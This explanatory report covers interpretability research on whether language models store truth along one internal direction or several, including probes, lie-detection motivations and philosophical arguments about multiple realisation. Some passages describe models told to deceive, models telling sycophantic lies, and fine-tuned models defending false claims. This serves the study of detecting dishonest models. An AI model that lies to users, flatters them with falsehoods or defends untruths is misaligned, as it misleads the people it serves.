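# Whether neural networks represent truth and knowledge in one way or many

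## The question and how a network's internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Between input and output it computes many intermediate numbers, all of which researchers can record. Since about 2022, researchers have used these recordings to study whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the recorded numbers. Probes trained to predict truth often do very well on the kind of statement they were trained on, but their results on other kinds are mixed, and researchers disagree about why. Some hold that a model has one internal representation of truth, and others that it has several, each for different kinds of statement.

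In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They trained one at each of the 32 layers, or successive stages of computation, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separate true city sentences from false ones almost perfectly. On negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 label nearly every true sentence false and nearly every false one true, while those from the middle layers label them correctly. For arithmetic, even a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" does only somewhat better than guessing at layer 12, so a city probe from that layer has little information about the truth of sums to detect. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums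 sorts the city sentences very well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on ordinary truths do barely better than chance on lies told to please a user.

A probe's success or failure on new material is not enough to establish whether a model has one representation of truth or several. A probe trained on city sentences could succeed on new material because both kinds of text share a feature that merely correlates with truth. It could fail even if the model has a general representation of truth, because it learned a different feature from the city sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this feature could be close association. Paris and France often appear together in text, so plain city sentences that pair closely associated names are mostly the true ones. Adding "not" makes such a sentence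 false without changing the association, which would explain the reversal on negated sentences.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through the layers. At each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small conventional network then processes each list separately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". Attention adds information from "New" and "Orleans" to the list for "in". The prediction of the next token depends only on the last token's list at the last layer, from which a good model would predict "Louisiana".

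Both operations compute something from the list and add the result to it, rather than overwriting it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the state of that total at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, and a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations, one for each token at each of the 32 layers. Researchers have to choose among them. Most use the final token, often the full stop, because information flows only forwards, so earlier positions lack part of the sentence. There is less agreement about which layer to use, and Poulis and colleagues find that no single layer is best for every task.

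Most models also exist in two versions. The base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which commonly includes rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Post-training changes the network's parameters, so a finding about one version's activations may not hold for the other.

### What a probe computes

A linear probe consists of a list of weights *w*, as long as the activation *h*, and a single number *b*:

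score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The dot means multiplying each number in *h* by the corresponding number in *w* and adding up the products. A score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. When the labels are true and false, researchers call *w* a truth direction.

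There are several ways to find *w*. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and eight statements produced the invented values below. True city sentences average (2, 2) and false ones average (1, 1), so the difference of means gives *w* = (1, 1). Putting the boundary halfway between the averages gives *b* = −3.

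| Statement | Activation *h* | City probe: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 3 | Another direction: 5*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, true | (3, 1) | 1 | 17 |
| City, true | (1, 3) | 1 | 11 |
| City, false | (2, 0) | −1 | 10 |
| City, false | (0, 2) | −1 | 4 |
| Sum, true | (3, 0) | 0 | 15 |
| Sum, true | (4, 1) | 2 | 22 |
| Sum, false | (0, 3) | 0 | 6 |
| Sum, false | (1, 4) | 2 | 13 |

The city probe sorts the four city sentences perfectly into true and false, although neither number in the activation would be enough alone. It fails on the sums because it gives true and false ones the same scores.

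The standard measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The city probe has an AUROC of 1 on cities and 0.5 on sums, which is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe scores false statements above true ones, as happened with the negated sentences. This differs from guessing because the activations still separate true from false. AUROC also ignores where the boundary lies, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC on new material and still mislabel much of it until someone resets *b*.

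Researchers also compare the directions themselves. The cosine similarity of two directions *w* and *v* is *w* · *v* divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A probe trained on the four sums would have the direction (1, −1), which is at right angles to the city probe's direction.

The last column of the table weakens the case for two representations in the toy model. The single direction (5, 2) ranks every true city statement above every false one and every true sum above every false one, though each kind needs its own cut-off. Neither probe found this direction, because nothing in either training set favoured it. Ying and colleagues make the same point about real models, where poor transfer between kinds of material and dissimilar probes do not rule out a general direction.

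In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates little agreement but is still far above chance. A low cosine can also understate how similarly two probes classify statements. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100, so two probes that differ mostly along the rest can still classify statements alike.

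The dispute centers on whether probes transfer to new kinds of statements, because high accuracy on familiar ones can be weak evidence about the model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the letters and words of published test statements, without a language model. They reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y", so equal accuracy from a probe there is almost no evidence about the model. When Garg moved the word-based classifier from these number sentences to statements about Spanish vocabulary, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published truth probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer.

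### Changing activations as well as reading them

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Showing use requires an intervention. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the literature often conflates the two claims.

Activation patching is one kind of intervention. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and saved the activations. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which makes the statement false, and swapped in one saved activation at a time. If a swap moves the model's prediction from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carries something the prediction depends on. In LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, the effective swaps fell into three groups: at the city's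 name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The middle group is the natural place to look for a representation of whether the whole statement is true.

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations and changes nothing else. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts a well-known demonstration using a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set the direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge.

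For truth, the results depend on how *w* is computed. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from sentences about cities and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's internal states while it judged false statements about Spanish words. They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classify those statements about equally well. The best truth direction may therefore depend on whether it is used to classify statements or to change the model's judgments.

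### Why directions, and why not single neurons

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that a network will store a property along a straight line. A network doesn't have to do this, but there are decent reasons to expect it. Each layer takes in the residual stream through weighted sums, and a weighted sum is the same operation as *w* · *h*, so a later layer can pick up a property stored along a direction with almost no extra computation. The training data may also favor linear storage for truth in particular. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that registers which sort of text it is processing can therefore better predict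 what comes next.

The hypothesis is false if it means that networks store everything this way. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weaker claim, that some properties lie along directions, is true but hard to refute, since any failed case can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the place in the network, the property and the data. Their best illustration comes from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62 to 75 percent accurate when trained to distinguish black pieces from white, but reached 99 percent when trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece". The network did represent the board, but the first probes targeted the wrong property. Whenever a probe for "true"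 does badly, the cause could be similar.

A direction usually involves many neurons, the individual units whose values make up a layer's output. If each neuron stood for one property, a layer could represent only as many properties as it has neurons, far fewer than a language model needs. Beckmann and Queloz describe the standard explanation, superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles than directions exactly at right angles, so a network can store more properties than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where activating one property faintly activates its neighbours. The interference is tolerable because any given text involves only a few of the properties at once. Superposition means that no single neuron is likely to represent truth, and that a probe's *w* may include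 a little of several neighbouring properties.

### Five answers and what hangs on them

The answers now in play are these:

- There is one direction for the truth of factual statements, at least in large enough models, as Marks and Tegmark argue.
- There is a small shared subspace, such as the two-dimensional one that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in 2024 to cover both plain and negated sentences.
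- Each kind of task has its own direction, and these have little in common, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, conclude.
- Directions of every degree of generality exist side by side, from some that work on everything to some that work on one domain, which is the view of Ying and colleagues.
- No representation stays fixed, because the direction that separates true from false answers at the start of a conversation can rank them in reverse a few turns later, as Lampinen and colleagues observed.

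The answer matters for lie detection, because developers have to train a detector on cases where the right label is known but want to use it where the label is unknown. If the first answer is right, training on statements about cities, which are easy to collect and check, might be enough to catch a kind of deception that no one has yet seen. If the third is right, the detector must be trained on examples of the kind of deception it is meant to find. If the fourth is right, broad training helps, but the detector may still miss a new kind of lie. The fifth is worse in one respect, since a detector that passed every test on short prompts could start to give reversed readings partway through a long conversation.

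The question also affects what it means to speak of a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that would reveal whether a person accepts a claim. They want such readings for practical purposes, such as checking whether a model that recommends job candidates gives its real reasons. The comparison assumes that there is one thing to scan for. If a model represents the truth of city sentences along one direction and the truth of calculations along another, "what the model believes" refers to two readings, and some sentences fall between the two kinds. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences of this sort, which list five cities and state that exactly two of them are in Germany. A probe trained on these sentences classifies them fairly well, while a probe trained on plain city sentences does much worse, even though every fact involved is about a city's location.

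## Truth, belief, correctness and honesty as distinct things to detect

A brain scan of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein imagine would detect belief. Most truth probes, however, learn from labels that record whether a claim is true, which is a different matter whenever the model is mistaken. Researchers may want to detect any of four properties:

- a statement is true
- the model takes the statement to be true
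- the model's own answer is correct
- the model asserts what it takes to be true, which is honesty

Suppose a small model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A user asks it whether the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true, once after telling it to answer honestly and once after telling it to lie.

| Instruction | Model's answer | Statement true? | Model takes it to be true? | Answer correct? | Answer honest? |
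|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No two of the last four columns match, so a perfect detector for one property would make mistakes if used to detect any of the others. The lie is the correct answer because the liar is wrong about the facts.

Most datasets separate the properties far less well. If the model knows every fact in a dataset, "true" and "taken to be true" have the same labels, and so do "correct" and "honest", because an answer that matches the model's belief also matches the facts. Experimenters like easy facts because they can be fairly sure the model knows them, but the four properties are hardest to tell apart on those facts.

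### What each property requires

A model has access to truth only through what it has learned, so even a probe trained on perfect truth labels can recover only the information the model has. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that "truth" is an idealised concept and that such probes may not measure it, since models learn largely by imitating human-written text.

A system can also carry information without having beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow believes nothing. They hold that being false is enough to make a belief defective, but not an act of imagining. A base model's internal states serve to predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might serve that purpose well. Hofweber and colleagues therefore argue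 that a base model may have no beliefs, and that post-training which rewards truthful answers can give it some. Probes can't test this criterion because it depends on how a network was trained, and two networks with identical weights but different training histories would have identical activations. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief-like representations are easier to test. In this report, "the model takes it to be true" means only that the network holds the information and can rely on it when answering.

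Belief can also be partial. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a question to an uncertain agent can mean either "what do you believe?" or "what is your best guess?" A model that gives a statement a 60 percent chance and answers "yes" is honest on the second reading, but arguably not on the first. The paper also uses the example of a football-style referee to show how an honest speaker can say something false. The referee may have been unable to know what happened, or may have had all the information but misjudged it out of paranoia.

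*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty in language models by eliciting a model's belief separately from its statement under pressure. It scores honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Probe researchers usually measure correctness by comparing the statement with the facts. A mismatch between statement and belief is not always a lie. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list jokes, metaphors, fiction and role play as cases where a speaker says something false without lying, and note that it is controversial whether models can make assertions at all.

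### Searching for knowledge without labels

If the target is what the model takes to be true, labels are a problem, because experimenters know only what they themselves take to be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the idea that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that few other things in a network behave this way. It works as follows:

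1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability *p* that the text is true, choosing the weights that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

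loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition without distinguishing true from false, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The method answers a question by averaging *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). Swapping *p*(yes) and *p*(no) leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

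Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2 percent accurate after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. A more telling test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of the method's probe went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe was therefore not simply tracking UnifiedQA's output.

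In a LessWrong post, Hänni compares the method to Ramsification, a philosophical technique for giving meaning to theoretical terms. One lists all of a theory's claims about "electrons", then takes the word to refer to whatever makes those claims most nearly true. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind similarly define mental states by the role they play. Hänni recognized that some convoluted candidate might fit the description as well as the intended one, but hoped that searching only among features a network has learned would exclude most of these. However, the description used by Burns and colleagues requires only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 and that one of them is near zero.

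### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions fits this description perfectly. Let *f* be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Now take a probe with *p*(yes) = *f* and *p*(no) = 1 − *f*:

- The first term of the loss is [*f* − (1 − (1 − *f*))]² = 0.
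- Either *f* or 1 − *f* is 0, so the second term is also 0.
- The averaged prediction is [*f* + (1 − (1 − *f*))]/2 = *f*.

The probe has the lowest possible loss and sorts questions by their number of letters. A second proof starts from any existing probe and replaces *p* with 1 − *p* on any chosen set of questions. This change can turn one classification into any other, and it leaves the loss unchanged once the second term treats probabilities near 1 the same way as those near 0.

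The proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could compute them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. If the method does find knowledge, it must be because knowledge is prominent in the activations, since the loss does not favour it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds when the prompts contain another prominent feature. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, adding the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the level expected by chance, and many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In the next experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.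 Simpler methods that ignore consistency gave similar results in both experiments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the paired texts, but the next most salient difference need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the Alice probes may be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking the opinion itself. A third experiment is harder to explain this way. The model had to identify a text's topic, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. She stated no view on the final text, but almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still predicted her wrong answer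 about companies while doing well on other topics.

### What a simulated speaker believes

A truth probe might also detect a fifth thing, the opinion of a particular person such as Alice. A model that predicts text by many kinds of people would benefit from representing what each of them believes, and those beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. A well-informed person's beliefs would also match the labels on everything the experimenter could check. The direct evidence is weaker than this argument. In an accompanying forum post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues report searching Chinchilla for the mistaken beliefs of political groups and finding only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them still thought it 90 to 95 percent likely that the method can detect such beliefs.

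Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models so that a speaker's answer can differ from the truth. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic error when "Bob" appears. On addition problems, for example, Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit increased by one, so he would call "37 + 15 = 62" true.

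Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where "the statement is true" and "the model will call it true" have identical labels. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ. A score of 0 meant that a probe tracked the truth no better than a probe for Bob's answers does, and 100 percent meant that it tracked the truth as well as a truth probe does when the model is truthful. The best method scored 89 percent. When the probes were also trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it scored 75 percent, with an AUROC of 0.79.

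Probes from the middle layers usually continued to match the truth, while those from later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The truth could still be recovered at the final layer, where a probe trained with the correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The late probes that switched had probably learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which also fitted their labels. The models therefore seem to represent both the truth and their upcoming answer at the same time.

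Contrast-consistent search recovered only 54 percent on the hard questions, but its probes rarely matched Bob's false answers. This bias towards the truth in this setting counts somewhat in the method's favour, even though the method's loss does not explain the bias.

Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when Mallen and colleagues applied them to Alice's prompts. This may mean that the models represent Bob's opinion even when he is absent. But Bob's errors follow simple rules, so the probes could be detecting a raised first digit rather than anyone's opinion.

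Personas with a full set of beliefs are a better test. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin, and measured how a truth probe scored falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. On their scale, 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. This suggests that the probe mostly did not track the character's beliefs.

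The effect was larger with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The probe's score for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent after the role-play training. After a third method, which trains a character more deeply, the model defended false claims 62 percent of the time, but the probe's score rose by only 0.12. How firmly a model defends a claim is evidently a poor guide to how a truth probe will score it.

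### Instructions to say the opposite

A model's output also stops matching the truth when a user tells it to answer wrongly. Lampinen and colleagues used basic science questions to find a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples. False answers soon scored as more factual than true ones. They suggest that the direction may have tracked the behaviour the model treats as correct, which in ordinary conversation is answering truthfully. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the data used to find the direction, and the new direction still scored true answers as more factual under this instruction.

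That direction still reversed in longer role-play conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation. For example, when the model appeared to have been claiming spiritual powers, its answers about those powers swapped places along the direction, while its answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were. The first reversal seems to have happened because the probe picked up the wrong property. The second could mean that the repaired direction tracks what the current character believes, but this fits poorly with the tiny shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The conflict remains unresolved because the two studies used different models and topics, and only Lampinen and colleagues followed the probe through a developing conversation.

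In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared three instructions. One told the model to be truthful, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess each statement incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the facts.

| Model | Statements | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Plain | 97.3 | 97.1 | 10.3 |
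| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Negated | 93.6 | 92.9 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Plain | 98.1 | 97.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Negated | 95.8 | 95.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain | 96.0 | 96.1 | 92.2 |

Llama and Gemma mostly followed the instructions on plain statements, but Mistral rarely did. Long and colleagues trained probes on Llama and Gemma to predict the "True" or "False" answer each instruction required. The probes did well under all three instructions, and their accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains and that later layers reverse the answer.

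The probes cannot establish this, because under the deceptive instruction the label is the truth label inverted. A truth direction with its sign flipped would predict it perfectly, and so would a direction for the answer the model is about to give. To distinguish the two, one could train a probe under the truthful instruction, apply it to activations from the deceptive one, and check whether its readings reverse.

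Long and colleagues also report that the representations shift. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and averaged the features over all statements. The averages under truthful and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. In Llama, the averages under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. This is good evidence that the network encodes the instruction, but weak evidence that its representation of truth changes. If the instruction adds the same vector *d* to every activation, the score of a linear truth probe with weights *w* changes by *w* · *d* for true and false statements alike, and its AUROC stays the same. Long and colleagues did no interventions, so it is also unclear whether the features they found help produce the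 false answers.

### When two directions are not two realisers

Multiple realisation requires one property to be realised in several ways. Mercury and digital thermometers, for example, measure temperature by different means. A thermometer and a barometer measure different properties, even in a place where hot days usually have high pressure. Similarly, if one probe tracks whether a statement is true and another tracks which answer comes next, we should expect their directions to differ, and a low cosine between them is not evidence that truth has several representations. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what it represents, and multiple realisation requires different vehicles with the same content.

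Some of the reported variety in how networks represent truth disappears once we distinguish the properties being detected. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction for whether an answer is accurate is nearly at right angles to the direction for the confidence the model expresses. These are two properties, since people can be right without sounding sure. The difference between the middle and late layers of the quirky models is a similar case, and so is the first reversal that Lampinen and colleagues observed.

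The difference between truth and honesty does not explain some probe failures. For example, Ying and colleagues' truth probes miss lies told to please a user. When a model knowingly asserts something false, its statement is false, disbelieved, incorrect and dishonest, so a probe that tracked truth or belief should have caught these lies. The probes may instead have learned something that only correlates with truth, such as close association between names.

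The explanation is weakest where researchers used one kind of label throughout. Azizian and colleagues found directions that differed between tasks, though all of them predicted whether a model's own answer was correct. Poulis and colleagues trained all their probes on whether a statement was true, yet some transferred poorly. Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on the same statements before and after inducing emergent misalignment, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. But the original probe registered the rise in false statements at least as strongly as the new one, so a changed direction does not necessarily mean that the old one stopped working.

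It is reasonable to treat two properties as different when a case that can be judged on both can have one without the other. For example, a statement can be true but disbelieved, and an answer can be correct but dishonest. Truth about cities and truth about sums cannot differ in this way, because they are both truth, applied to different sentences. Counting them as different properties anyway would mean that nothing ever counts as multiply realised. If a network represents them along different directions, and each direction really tracks truth, that is a candidate for multiple realisation.

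## The argument from multiple realisability

Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1960s, usually with pain as the example. Mind–brain identity theorists held that each type of sensation is a type of brain process, just as water is H₂O. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, multiple realisability came to prominence as an objection to that theory, and the view built on it is still the mainstream one. Critics of that view have worked out in some detail when two realisers really differ, a question probe researchers also face.

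### Pain and corkscrews

Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), proposed that pain is a functional state, one that counts as pain because of its place in an organism's overall organisation. He described an organism with a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table contains no other information about the internal states, so creatures with very different bodies could fit the same one. Putnam expected the table for a creature that can feel pain to include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for bodily damage whose signals the creature strongly disprefers.

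Corkscrews are a simpler case. A waiter's corkscrew pulls the cork with one lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two arms that raise the screw through gears. The waiter's lever can't be what makes something a corkscrew, because the winged one lacks it.

For pain, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state is pain because of the role it plays.
2. Physically different kinds of state can play this role.
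3. If pain were identical with one of these kinds, a creature could be in pain only by being in a state of that kind.
4. Pain is therefore not identical with any of them.

The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to. Recent critics mostly attack the second premise.

Putnam supported that premise by arguing that an identity theorist would need to find a physical-chemical state that mammal, reptile and octopus brains can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admitted that this was possible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly identical structures, so evolution might also have produced the same physical basis for pain twice. But identity theorists made their claim about every psychological state, so their theory would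 be false if even one state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in the octopus.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, set out three kinds of evidence:

- **Brains.** Different structures can serve the same function. An injury early in life, for example, can lead to a right-handed person's language functions developing in the right hemisphere.
- **Evolution.** Similar environments can give unrelated species similar bodies with different physiology underneath, and the same may be true of their psychology.
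- **Machines.** If psychological terms can apply to machines at all, someone could probably build one that resembles an organism psychologically but not physically.

Researchers had observed only the evidence from brain injury. The other two are reasons to expect further cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry distinguishes multiple realisation, which requires actual cases, from multiple realisability, which requires only possible ones. Possible cases are enough to refute an identity that is supposed to hold necessarily, but they are much less useful for finding out how a particular network works.

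### Why a list of realisers is not enough

An identity theorist could reply that pain is identical with a disjunction of all the states that realise it: human brain state A, or octopus brain state B, and so on. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. Block and Fodor objected more specifically that one physical state can realise different mental states at different times. If state A sometimes realises pain and sometimes hunger, it belongs in both disjunctions, and the theory implies that anyone in state A is both in pain and hungry.

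Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, explained why such lists are also of little use to science. Write *S* for the terms of a higher-level science, such as psychology or economics, and *P* for the terms of physics. To reduce a higher-level law to physics, one needs:

- the higher-level law itself, *S*₁ → *S*₂
- bridge laws that connect the two vocabularies, *S*₁ ↔ *P*₁ and *S*₂ ↔ *P*₂
- a physical law, *P*₁ → *P*₂

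Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. It applies to monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. *P*₁ would therefore have to be an open-ended list of physical descriptions, and physics has no law about the things on that list, even though each exchange is a physical event. Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position, partly because a single nervous system may achieve the same psychological end by many neurological means.

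### Identities restricted to a species

David Lewis thought that identity and multiple realisation only appear to conflict. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" contradict each other unless they are about different weeks. Similarly, pain could be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, in humans and something else in molluscs.

Established science contains identities of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but a different quantity in a solid, and even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature. Physicists still regard temperature as a textbook case of reduction. Putnam used "temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" as a model of a true identity, but this identity also needs Lewis's restriction.

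Lewis's reply does not refute the argument's conclusion, since pain in general is still not identical with C-fibre firing, but it makes that conclusion less damaging, provided the restrictions stay fairly broad. Ned Block objected in 1978 that they might have to become so narrow that psychologists could no longer state their generalisations. Terence Horgan later suggested that a mental state might have many realisers even in one person at a single moment. If so, restricting the identity to a species or even a person would not be enough.

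### Jade and projection

Jaegwon Kim accepted restricted identities and concluded that the general kind was of little use to science. His example was jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every stone in a sample of jade is jadeite, a finding about how those stones melt gives no reason to expect the same of nephrite. "Jade" therefore does not support projection, which is inference from observed cases to new ones.

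Defenders of multiple realisation therefore face a dilemma. If the realisers of pain differ as much as the two minerals do, findings about human pain will not carry over to octopuses, and pain is a poor scientific kind. If the findings do carry over, the realisers presumably have something physical in common, and the case for multiple realisation weakens. Kim based this argument on the principle that sciences classify things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. Colin Klein similarly argued that few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass.

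The analogy with jade is imperfect, because nothing is jade because of the role it plays. Observing some corkscrews supports the prediction that the next one will pull corks, but not that it will rust. Whether a property projects depends on whether it belongs to the role or to the realiser. Not all predictions based on the role are trivial, though Kim could answer that they are. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A description of the pedestrian's neurons and muscles would not reveal the general pattern, because people can learn the number, notice an emergency and dial in indefinitely many physical ways. So successful projection doesn't imply that the realisers are physically alike.

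### When two realisers really differ

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had been comparing minds and brains at different levels of detail. Those philosophers counted a human and an octopus as sharing hunger because of a loose resemblance, but counted their brain states as different because of small discrepancies. Bechtel and Mundale held that mental states can be identified with brain states across species once both are compared at the same level of detail. They also pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which works because the mechanisms are similar. Carrie Figdor replied that neuroscientists also recognise degeneracy, where different structures perform the same function. Brain scans often show different areas active in different people doing the same task, and sometimes in one person who repeats it.

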